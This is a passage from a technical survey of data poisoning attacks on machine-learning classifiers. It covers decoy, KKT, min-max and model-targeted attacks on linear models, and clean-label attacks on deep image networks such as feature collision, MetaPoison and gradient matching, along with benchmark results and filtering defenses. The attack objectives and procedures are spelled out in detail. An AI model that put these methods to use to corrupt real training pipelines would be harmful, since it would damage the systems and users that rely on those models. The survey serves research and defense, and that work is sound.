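A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. The low loss matters because the victim learns whatever parameters fit its whole training set best, and 3% poison can't hold it at parameters that fit the clean data badly. To find a decoy, the attacker

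1. trains a model on the clean data;
2. picks test examples that this model fits badly and flips their labels;
3. adds several copies of the flipped examples to the clean data;
4. trains a second model on the mixture and uses its parameters as the decoy.

The flipped examples never enter the victim's data. They only serve to produce a model that makes mistakes on the test set.

A short argument shows why the decoy still fits the clean data. Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data and θ_d the decoy, and let ρ be the number of flipped examples as a fraction of the clean data. The decoy minimizes the loss on the mixture, so its total loss there is no higher than that of θ_c. Since losses are never negative, and leaving aside the penalty on large parameters,

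(loss of θ_d on clean data) ≤ (loss of θ_c on clean data) + ρ · (loss of θ_c on the flipped examples).

The last term is usually small because a model that fits an example badly tends to fit its flipped version well. If ρ is 0.1 and the average loss on the flipped examples is 0.5, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.05 above the minimum.

For Enron, Koh and colleagues varied the number of copies and the threshold for choosing examples, which gave 99 candidate decoys. They dropped any candidate that had lower test error and higher training loss than another candidate, and attacked with the remaining 48.

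### The KKT attack

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples cancel. This is the KKT condition that gives the attack its name. Let G be the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, including the gradient of the victim's penalty. The two-point theorem from the same paper allows the attacker to use copies of just one positive point x₊ and one negative point x₋, with budgets ε₊ and ε₋ that add up to ε. The attacker chooses them to minimize

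‖G + ε₊ ∇ℓ(θ_d; x₊, +1) + ε₋ ∇ℓ(θ_d; x₋, −1)‖²

among the points that pass the filters. If the result is zero, a victim with a strictly convex training loss learns exactly θ_d. All the gradients are taken at the fixed decoy, so the attacker never retrains the victim during the search and never needs a Hessian.

For an SVM, a point inside the margin has the gradient −yx, so the expression becomes ‖G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖². If ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed and the filters are convex, minimizing this expression is a convex problem, and a standard solver can find the global minimum. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of splitting the budget between the classes for each decoy.

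In the one-parameter model from the first section, the attacker can solve for the poisoned point directly. Suppose the target slope is 0.5. At that slope, the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have gradients of −0.5 and −2. The victim learns this slope if all the gradients sum to zero, so the poisoned point's gradient must be 2.5. With the label −1, its gradient is (0.5x + 1)x, which gives x ≈ 1.45.

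The attacker cannot reach a slope of −0.5, because the clean gradients at that slope add up to −7.5 and the poisoned point can supply at most 0.5, at x = 1. Using that point anyway would give a slope of 0.667, which does less damage than the more modest target of 0.5. On Enron, however, aiming for an unattainable decoy sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a modest one, so the attacker tries many decoys and keeps the most harmful result.

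Decoys also help attackers get past the filter that discards examples with a high training loss. The influence attack relies on concentrated poison to pass this filter, which isn't guaranteed to work. An attacker with a decoy knows roughly what model the victim will end up with, and can require every poisoned point to have a low loss under that model.

### The min-max attack

The min-max attack grew out of the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues. As in those certificates, the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together stands in for the test loss, so the attacker maximizes the same function that the victim minimizes:

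max over P, min over θ, of (average loss on the clean data) + ε · (average loss on P).

This is a saddle-point problem. If the loss is convex, the attacker can swap the maximum and the minimum and solve it with a single run of gradient descent on θ. This search, which also produced the certificates, finds at each step the accepted point that the current model fits worst. After a warm-up period, the attacker uses the points found in the next εn steps as the poison.

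This method's weakness is that the total can be high just because the victim fits the poison badly. With a small budget, the victim may fit the clean data instead of the poison, which leaves the test error low. The loss filter also easily catches poison with a high loss.

Koh and colleagues fixed both problems by accepting only points whose loss under the decoy is at most 0.25. For the hinge loss, this means the decoy must assign the point its given label with a margin of at least 0.75. Points with high loss under the current model and low loss under the decoy pull the victim toward the decoy. On Enron, the loss filter held the error to 10.0% when the attack used no decoys, but the attack reached 23.7% with them.

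The min-max attack also works with more than two classes. Poisoning an SVM with k classes can take k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits, so a KKT attacker can't try every way of dividing the budget among them. The min-max attack instead chooses a label at each step. With 3% poison, it raised the error of a classifier for the ten digits from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the distance filter. Because it uses training loss in place of test loss, it suits only indiscriminate attacks, while the influence and KKT attacks can target particular test examples.

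### Seconds or minutes instead of hours

Koh and colleagues compared the three attacks with 3% poison and filters that the attacker fitted once, on the clean data:

| Attack | Enron error (2.9% without poison) | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB error (11.9% without poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

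The KKT attack was more than 600 times faster than the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The min-max attack's time is harder to interpret. Its first decoy took 28 minutes to process and already gave an error of 23.0%, well past the 17% mark. At that rate, all 48 decoys would take about 22 hours.

The difference in error between the KKT and min-max attacks may be noise, since both round word counts at random. Both beat the influence attack by a larger margin, but refitting the filters during the influence attack narrows that margin by raising its error to at least 21%.

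### Poison designed for the wrong victim

In those experiments, the attacker knew exactly how the victim trained. Koh and colleagues then kept the Enron poison fixed and changed the victim's training in three ways. They varied the strength of the penalty on large parameters, replaced exact training with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss.

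With the new optimizer or the new loss function, all three attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. The loss filter depends on the parameters the victim learns, while the distance filter depends only on where the points lie. Poisoned points with a low loss under one model can therefore have a high loss under another, so an attacker who is unsure about the victim should choose points with a loss well below the expected threshold.

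The attacker had assumed a penalty strength of 0.09, and the victim's ranged from 0.009 to 0.9. With the weakest penalty and the distance filter, the min-max attack still produced an error of 22%, but the influence attack produced less than 10%. This may be because the influence gradient contains the inverse Hessian, which depends heavily on the penalty in directions where the data vary little. Overall, the min-max attack was the most robust to these mismatches and the influence attack the least.

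Against the distance filter, a stronger penalty generally raised the error because the model fit the clean data worse. Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that their attacks don't rely on overfitting. But a stronger penalty sometimes helped the loss filter catch more of the poison.

### Does a stronger penalty protect the victim?

*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano and others, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It disputes the findings of Xiao and colleagues on feature selection, not those of Koh and colleagues, and its experiments differ from the Enron ones in several ways:

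| | Koh and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Linear SVM with filters | Logistic regression without filters |
| Clean training data | 4,137 emails | 512 images |
| Poison, as a share of the clean data | 3% | Up to 16.6% |
| Design of the poison | For one penalty strength, then fixed | Again for each penalty strength |
| Choice of penalty strength | Varied by the researchers | Learned from 171 trusted examples, or fixed for comparison |

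Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the attack did a lot of damage when the penalty was very weak or when the victim had tuned it on clean data before the attack. With a very strong penalty, the error barely rose as they added poison, but it was already high without any. When the victim kept retuning the penalty on trusted data, its error without an attack matched that of the model tuned on clean data, and under attack it rose moderately and then leveled off.

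They found the same pattern in a neural network with two hidden layers and 266,433 parameters, trained on features of dog and fish photographs. With a weak penalty, 16.6% poison raised its error to 12%. When the victim learned a separate penalty for each layer, the penalties on the later layers grew fastest, which suggests that the attack mainly changed those layers.

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found victims vulnerable when the penalty was tuned on clean data, as it was for the Enron victim. They differ on the effect of a stronger penalty. Koh and colleagues measured how existing poison affects a more heavily penalized model, including any accuracy lost to underfitting. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the victim choose a penalty strength that works well on clean examples, so it can avoid underfitting badly. Neither paper tested this kind of retuning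 against concentrated poison that passes filters.

### Getting the influence gradient without a linear solver

The KKT attack is fast because its search is convex for an SVM, which isn't true of most other models. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, developed a more general method that keeps the two-level problem but avoids solving a linear system with the Hessian. Their penalty is on failing to train properly, not on large parameters. The attacker adjusts the poisoned input x and the parameters θ together to minimize

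−T(θ) + (γ/2) ‖∇θ F(θ, x)‖².

The first term rewards a high test loss. The second keeps θ close to a point where the training gradient is zero, and the attacker gradually increases γ to enforce this more strictly.

The inverse Hessian appears without anyone computing it. Write r for the training gradient that remains, ∇θ F. For a fixed x, the best θ satisfies γHr = g, where g is the test gradient, so r = H⁻¹g/γ. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to x is then

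(γ/n) rᵀM = (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹M.

This is the influence gradient with its sign reversed, because the attacker is now minimizing. The factor γ cancels. In the one-parameter model with the poisoned point at x = 1 and γ = 10, θ settles at 0.658 instead of the true minimum of 0.667. The resulting gradient is 0.132, and the exact value is 0.130.

Unlike unrolling, the method uses memory that doesn't grow with the length of the training run. It can fail on a neural network because the training gradient is also zero at maxima and saddle points. Mehra and Hamm reduce this risk by adding a small multiple of the training loss when they update θ.

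They tested the penalty method on the digit experiment of Muñoz-González and colleagues, in which logistic regression trains on 1,000 images and classifies 87% of the test images correctly. With 60 poisoned images, the method lowered the accuracy to 67.6%. An attack that solved the linear system approximately lowered it to 66.9% but took about twice as long. Random label flips lowered it only to 84.6%.

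The back-gradient attack had reduced accuracy to 79% in 2017. Mehra and Hamm took that figure from the earlier paper without rerunning the attack, so some of the gap between the two results may come from tuning. Even so, the 2017 result probably understated how much damage 60 images can do to this model.

### Reaching a target model one point at a time

The KKT attack doesn't guarantee that the victim will end up near the decoy, and the attacker has to fix the number of poisoned points in advance. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, removed both limitations for convex models. Given a target model θ_d, their attacker

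1. trains a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison chosen so far;
2. finds the permitted point where the loss of θ_t exceeds the loss of θ_d by the most;
3. adds that point to the poison and repeats.

The largest loss difference in step 2 also measures how far the victim still is from the target. When it is close to zero, no permitted point exists on which the victim does much worse than the target. With T poisoned points, the attack brings this distance down to at most

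[R(T) + (loss of θ_d on clean data) − (loss of θ_c on clean data)] / (cT),

where the losses are totals, c is a constant for the problem and R(T) is the regret, as in the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues but summed over all rounds instead of averaged. With suitable regularization, the regret grows only like log T, so the distance shrinks toward zero. The bound also supports the advice to choose decoys with a low clean loss, because they take fewer points to reach.

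A second theorem gives the minimum number of points that any attacker needs to reach a given target. For the victim to learn θ_d, no other model may have a lower total training loss. If some other model has a total loss on the clean data that is 1,000 lower, and no permitted point can favor θ_d by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 500 points. (This example leaves out the penalty on large parameters, which the theorem includes.)

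Suya and colleagues tested the attack on the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They picked three groups of low-income people whom an SVM classified perfectly, and tried to get them all classified as high-income. The attack made the SVM misclassify at least 99.5% of each group, but this took between 1,866 and 2,163 poisoned points, equal to 12–14% of the clean data. The theoretical minimum was only 11–14% lower, so no attack on those targets could have used far fewer points.

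When the goal was to raise the overall error, the KKT attack did about as well as the new attack against SVMs but far worse against logistic regression. On the dog and fish photographs, with 181 poisoned points, logistic regression kept 99.5% accuracy under the KKT attack but fell to 72.5% under the new one. In logistic regression, the strength of a point's pull on the model depends on where the point lies, so the KKT search is no longer convex. Step 2 of the new attack also requires a non-concave search, but a much easier one.

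Suya and colleagues guarantee that the attack approaches its target model, but not that this target is the worst model the attacker could reach. They still chose targets with Koh and colleagues' label-flipping method. The attack also retrains the model for every new point, although adding two copies of each point at once roughly halved the running time with little loss of effectiveness.

### Mislabeled points in the densest region

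Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether poisoning a linear classifier requires bilevel optimization at all. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places points with the wrong label where the other class is densest. It estimates the density at x by averaging

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h)

over examples xᵢ of that class, where h is the average distance between them, and follows the gradient of this density uphill. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but not the victim's training set, and never trains a model.

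The attacker speeds up the search by building each poisoned point as a weighted sum of a few real examples and adjusting only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for 784-pixel images of digits, and 30 were enough for color images with 3,072 values.

In theory these are poor positions. In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues showed that the point that most affected the validation loss lay far from the dense region. But with 20% of the training set poisoned, their attack did about as much damage as gradient-based bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's penalty was weak. It was also faster. On pairs of digits, it took about 11 seconds, compared with 123–168 seconds for the bilevel attack on an SVM and 261–460 seconds for the one on logistic regression. For logistic regression on color images, it took less than 9 seconds, while the bilevel attack took 1.8–4.9 hours.

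For SVMs, Cinà and colleagues compared their attack with the original 2012 method, and for logistic regression with a later adaptation of it. They did not test the KKT or min-max attacks, which had already cut the running time for SVMs. The models they attacked had no filters. A mislabeled point at the center of the other class has a slab score equal to the squared distance between the two centroids, so a slab filter would probably rank it as highly suspicious. With a fifth of the data under the attacker's control, careful placement may also matter less than at 3%. The experiments show that an attacker with that much poison can ruin an undefended linear classifier without using a gradient that is slow to compute.

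### Why some datasets resist every attack

Even with better algorithms, some datasets remained much harder to poison than others. In the 2020 experiments, the model-targeted attack needed 32 poisoned points, or 1.8% of the clean data, to raise an SVM's error on dog and fish photographs to about 10%. It needed 5,458 points, or 42%, to do the same on handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues had suspected that Enron and IMDB were easy to attack because they have many features and their classes are harder to separate with a linear boundary, but they left the question open.

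In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks on the same datasets, with 3% poison and no filters. The four attacks usually did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The strongest attack raised an SVM's error by less than 4 percentage points on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, by about 9 points on the dog and fish photographs, and by more than 30 points on Enron. Logistic regression gave similar results.

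The error before the attack doesn't explain this. All four attacks had little effect on the Adult data, although linear models misclassify many of the people in it even without poison. Suya and colleagues also made an easier version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary, and the attacks still raised its error by more than 30 points.

They explain the differences with three properties, each measured after projecting the data onto a line. Data are harder to poison if the two classes lie far apart, if each class has a small spread, and if the set of permitted poisoned points is small. They prove this for data drawn from two normal distributions and derive upper limits on the damage for more general data.

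A classifier with one weight and no intercept shows why an attacker needs a larger permitted set when the classes are farther apart. Suppose the clean positive examples are at x = s and the negative ones at −s, and the victim minimizes the hinge loss. The attacker places all the poison at x = R with a negative label. When the weight is near zero, the clean data pull it up with strength s, and the poison pulls it down with strength εR. If εR is greater than s, the weight becomes negative and the victim misclassifies every clean example. Otherwise, it classifies them all correctly. With ε = 0.03, the attacker must place the poison more than 33 times as far from zero as the clean data.

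The spread matters because shifting the boundary a little causes more errors when many clean examples lie near it.

On this account, a distance or slab filter works by shrinking the permitted set, which reduces how much each poisoned point can shift the model. The remaining damage depends on how well the features separate the classes, and Suya and colleagues suggest that better features could make a model harder to poison.

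The robustness of the resistant datasets is still partly an estimate, because nobody has computed the best possible attack on them. The lower bounds from 2020 offer some support. In the 1–7 experiment, any attack needs at least 3,850 points, or 30% of the clean data, to produce the particular corrupted model, though a different model with the same error might take fewer.

A small absolute increase in error can also be serious for an accurate classifier. A model whose error rises from 1% to 4% makes four times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may matter more in security applications, but judge vulnerability by the absolute increase.

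## 2018–2021: Correctly labeled image poisons against deep networks

The fast attacks on linear models let the attacker choose the labels of the poisoned points, and most of them need a convex training loss. An attacker who leaves pictures on the web for a company to collect, label and feed to a deep network can't choose the labels, and the network's training loss isn't convex. By 2017, altered pictures with correct labels could fool a deep network if only its last layer was retrained, but back-gradient optimization had essentially failed against a network in which every layer was trained.

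Between 2018 and 2020, overlapping teams around the University of Maryland closed much of this gap with four attacks. In each, the attacker picks a target image t, which the victim will see only after training, and wants the victim to label it as another class. The poisoned points are slightly altered, correctly labeled pictures of that other class. None of the attacks uses the influence gradient. They differ mainly in how much of the victim's training the attacker simulates instead.

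### Matching the target's features

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular fish for a dog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a picture of a dog, called the base image b, and search for an image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer. The first term pulls the poisoned image's features toward those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. This method is called feature collision.

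Koh and Liang moved the pixels along Jᵀ · dT/dφ, where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and computing dT/dφ requires the inverse Hessian. Feature collision multiplies Jᵀ by the difference φ(x) − φ(t) instead. The attacker needs the network that computes the features, but not the victim's other training data, and never retrains a model during the search.

This works with frozen features because if x and t have the same features, the last layer has to give them the same prediction. A victim that learns to classify x as a dog will therefore classify the fish as a dog too.

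Shafahi and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment. They attacked each of 1,099 test images by adding one poisoned image to the training set. Every attack succeeded, compared with 57% for the influence attack. Average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most 2 levels out of 255. Koh and Liang allowed even smaller changes, so the two success rates aren't quite comparable. The victim network was also easy to attack, because its last layer had more weights than there were training images and could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

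The attack became much harder when training could change every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They took a network that was already trained and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for 10 more epochs (passes through the data).

A single poisoned image failed when the network's early layers were also fine-tuned. Its features had matched the target's only because of flaws in those layers, which fine-tuning corrected. The poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where they were. The final decision boundary barely moved, whereas in the frozen network the poisoned image had rotated it by 23 degrees on average.

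To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues first blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different base images. The resulting poisons, equal to 0.1% of the training data, made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get airplanes classified as frogs succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of those the network classified with the least confidence. The attack failed if the optimization, the variety of base images or the blending was missing.

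### Surrounding the target

Two images with matching features in one network may have quite different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, wanted poison that would transfer to networks the attacker had never seen, so they relaxed the requirement. In their convex polytope attack, the features of k poisoned images only have to surround the target's features. The attacker uses m surrogate networks with features φ₁ to φₘ and minimizes

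½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

For each network, the weights cᵢⱼ are at least zero and add up to 1, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the poisoned images' features. The attacker adjusts the images and the weights together. Dividing by ‖φᵢ(t)‖² stops networks with large feature values from dominating the total.

A linear classifier's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If the class "ship" has the highest score at every poisoned image, it also has the highest score everywhere between them. For example, if poisoned images at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space are both classified as ships, a target at (0, 0) is too, though neither image is close to it. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the region the poisoned images span, some linear classifier gives the intended label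 to all of them but not to the target.

The victim networks were trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then their last layer was retrained on 500 others. Five of the 500, or 1%, were poisoned images of ships, and the targets were 50 images of frogs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 25.5 levels out of 255. The attacker designed the poison on 18 surrogate networks of six architectures and tested it on victims with those six architectures and two others. The convex polytope attack succeeded close to or more than 50% of the time on most victims, while feature collision with the same surrogates never exceeded 50%.

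The attack almost never worked when the victim fine-tuned all its layers. Zhu and colleagues applied the same objective to features from several layers, not just the last. This raised the success rate above 60% when the victim's architecture was among the surrogates, but the poison still transferred badly to GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed more from those of the surrogates.

The optimization is also slow, and it does not push the target further inside once the poisoned images surround it. A target near the edge of the surrounded region in the surrogates can easily fall outside it in the victim. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) fixes all the weights at 1/k, which puts the target at the center, and reports success rates about 50% higher for some victims.

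All of these attacks depend on a feature extractor that already exists when the poisoned images are added. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, and the poisoned images help shape its features from the first training step.

### Looking two training steps ahead

To attack such networks, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and to unrolling. Let A(θ) be the attacker's loss, meaning the loss on the target image with the label that the attacker wants. The attacker simulates two training steps on data that include the poisoned images P,

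θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇F(θ₀, P),

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇F(θ₁, P),

and then changes the poisoned images in the direction that lowers A(θ₂).

MetaPoison unrolls only two training steps, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled 60 to 200. Two are enough because it searches for poison that moves the victim a little closer to the intended error at any stage of training, rather than trying to predict the final model.

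Huang and colleagues found that poison designed on a single network fit that network's current weights too closely and failed on a new one. The attacker therefore averages A(θ₂) over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every update to the poison, each surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights. Huang and colleagues also argue that long unrolling accumulates numerical errors and overfits to one training run.

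The poisoned images could differ from the originals by up to 8 levels per pixel, plus a slight color shift that was the same for all pixels of the same color. For each class pair, Huang and colleagues attacked ten target images and trained six victim models from scratch for each. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. ResNet20, a common modern design, misclassified the target birds as dogs 72% of the time. Feature collision never succeeded when the victims were trained from scratch. In the easier fine-tuning setting, MetaPoison succeeded 100% of the time with about 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the data, and needed no blending.

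The attack also sometimes worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its architecture or methods. More than 15% of attempts succeeded when poisons made up 0.5% of the training data.

An attacker can use the same method for other goals by changing A. In one test, the poisoned images came from the target's own class and were meant to make the model misclassify the target, as someone might do to evade a face identification system. This succeeded for 100% of the trained models with a bird as the target and 95% with an airplane, but it required poisoning 10% of the training data.

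### Imitating a mislabeled image

MetaPoison requires too much computation for large datasets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that one CIFAR-10 attack takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. An attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. They proposed an attack that takes less than four hours.

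Their starting point is the crude attack that correct labels rule out, which is to put the target image itself into the training data with the wrong label. Every time the victim trained on that image, the gradient ∇A would enter the training step. An attacker who can't do this can still alter correctly labeled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. Gradient matching therefore minimizes

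1 − cos(∇A(θ), Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, or their dot product divided by both their lengths. The sum covers only the poisoned images, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. The parameters θ come from a single network already trained on clean data and stay fixed throughout. For ImageNet, anyone can download such a network.

Geiping and colleagues compare only the directions of the gradients because gradient size varies enormously during training. When they made the attack match size as well, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%, although matching size worked better on very narrow networks.

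### Why gradient matching needs no inverse Hessian

A training step of size η changes the parameters by −η∇F, where F is the victim's training loss. To a first approximation, this changes the attacker's loss A by −η(∇A · ∇F). If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, the dot product is positive, so the step lowers both losses.

The approximation ignores curvature, which could cancel the gain if the step is too long. If the gradient of A changes by at most L per unit of distance in θ, then

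A(θ − η∇F) ≤ A(θ) − η ‖∇A‖ ‖∇F‖ cos γ + (L/2) η² ‖∇F‖².

The attacker's loss is therefore certain to fall if

ηL < 2 cos γ · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇F‖.

Geiping and colleagues prove a slightly stricter version without the factor 2. (Their proposition prints the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof has it the right way up.)

Even a weak alignment can be enough to lower the attacker's loss. If ‖∇A‖ = 2, ‖∇F‖ = 0.5, cos γ = 0.1, L = 1 and the step size is 0.1, the middle term lowers the loss by 0.01 and the last term adds back at most 0.00125. One such step has little effect, but training takes thousands. If cos γ stays above some positive number from a certain step onward and the steps stay small enough, ∇A shrinks to zero. The victim then ends up at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, although its training doesn't directly minimize that loss.

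Unrolling links gradient matching to the influence gradient. Near a minimum, unrolling replaces H⁻¹ in the influence formula with a series that has one term for each training step. For a single step, only the first term, ηI, remains, and the slope of the attacker's loss becomes −(η/n) gᵀM, where g is now ∇A and M is the mixed derivative of the poisoned image's loss, as before. Gradient matching uses the same expression but adjusts for the lengths of the gradients. The inverse Hessian describes how strongly the other training examples will counteract the poison by the end of training. Gradient matching ignores that information, which is unreliable for deep networks anyway, and relies on the poison pushing the model the same way in every epoch.

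The proof has several gaps. The attacker aligns the gradients at one setting of the parameters, but the victim starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other settings. ∇F also includes contributions from the clean images, which make up at least 99% of the data in most experiments and normally work against the attack. A stationary point of A could still have a high loss. Real victims also train on small random batches with momentum, which the proposition doesn't cover.

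Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. In a clean network, it was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training made the attacker's error less likely. In a poisoned network, it stayed positive throughout. These results support their explanation but don't guarantee that the alignment will persist for other networks or targets.

### How well gradient matching works

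For a direct comparison, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with each of the four objectives. They used ten random targets and trained eight victims from scratch for each, with all the usual training techniques:

| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel changes up to 32 | ResNet-18, pixel changes up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |
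| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |

The feature-based attacks worked on the shallow network but not on the deeper ResNet-18. MetaPoison's figure for the shallow network comes from a run with a limit of 16, which worked better than 32. Its success rates here are mostly lower than in the MetaPoison paper, perhaps because the victim networks were larger and trained with image augmentation, and the class pairs were chosen at random. With only ten targets, the margins of error are wide, about 9 percentage points for gradient matching on the shallow network.

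Gradient matching was also the first of these attacks to work on ImageNet. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 8 levels, it succeeded against ResNet-18 for eight of ten targets, with one victim trained per target. The attack still worked when training images, including poisoned ones, were removed at random. It succeeded in all five runs with half of the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed.

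The attack was much weaker against Cloud AutoML. With 0.1% poison and pixel changes of up to 32 levels, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five predictions in every run. Attacking several images at once also leaves less poison for each. With a 1% budget, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

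### The attacks under common conditions

The papers' success rates are hard to compare, because each used its own network, dataset size and limit on image changes. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first recreated the original tests, with random targets and usually 100 trials, and then changed one condition at a time. The success rates of the two older attacks were:

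| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 92% | 88% |
| Victim's earlier training includes normalization and random crops and flips | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with a different optimizer (SGD) | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
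| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Mirror image of the target | 7% | 40% |

The success of feature collision depended heavily on an old, weak network and on large changes to the images. The original version has no hard limit on pixel changes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that it made unrecognizable, so the label was no longer obviously correct. The convex polytope attack still worked under a tighter limit on pixel changes but failed on an unfamiliar network architecture.

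Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that victims trained with SGD, the usual optimizer for image networks, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which the original papers used. Their table supports this only for the convex polytope attack (the paper's text gives 19% where the table has 12%). Feature collision did slightly better under SGD, so the other training changes must account for its drop in success.

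The mirror-image test matters for attacks on physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car can't control which photograph the camera will take of it. Flipping the picture was enough to make most attacks fail.

Even when two tests poison the same percentage of the training data, their results may not be comparable, because the size of the training set can change which attack works better. With 1% of the data poisoned, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%.

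The common protocol limits changes to each pixel to 8 levels. In one part, victim models with features learned from another dataset, CIFAR-100, have their last layer retrained on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In another, victim models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, with 250 poisoned images.

| Attack | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unknown network | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
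|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | 32% |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the first column, 16% for feature collision and 24% for the convex polytope. The ResNet-18 models misclassify about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so even without an attack, a given image is assigned to a particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. The success rates of around 1% are therefore hard to distinguish from no attack.

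Gradient matching's 26% is an average over three architectures. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 (the architecture used to design the poison), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues reported twice that 45% for ResNet-18 in their own tests, which allowed pixel changes twice as large as the benchmark does and trained victims for 40 epochs instead of 200. In their own run of the benchmark, they raised the average to 41% by designing the poison on six surrogates, two of each architecture, so an attacker who can guess a few likely architectures doesn't need to know the exact one.

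The poisoning budgets may also be unrealistically large. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 10% of one class is 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the smallest ImageNet budget mentioned above.

### Defenses and their costs

A victim can look for poisoned images by comparing the features of the training images. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find the k images closest to each training image in feature space and discard the training image if its label isn't the most common one among those k. A poisoned frog whose features match an airplane's has mostly airplanes as neighbors, so it is discarded. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they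 can't form a majority in any neighborhood.

This filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones in the feature-collision test. In the convex polytope test, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones, and the victim models' accuracy stayed at about 94%. No attack succeeded after filtering in either test. A filter that removes the images farthest from their class centroid caught only about half of the feature-collision images. It caught 509 of the 510 convex polytope images but also discarded 9.1% of the clean ones.

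Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. If the target's class is much smaller than the others, the filter misses more poison because there are too few neighbors to outvote it. They solve this by first duplicating images in the smaller classes.

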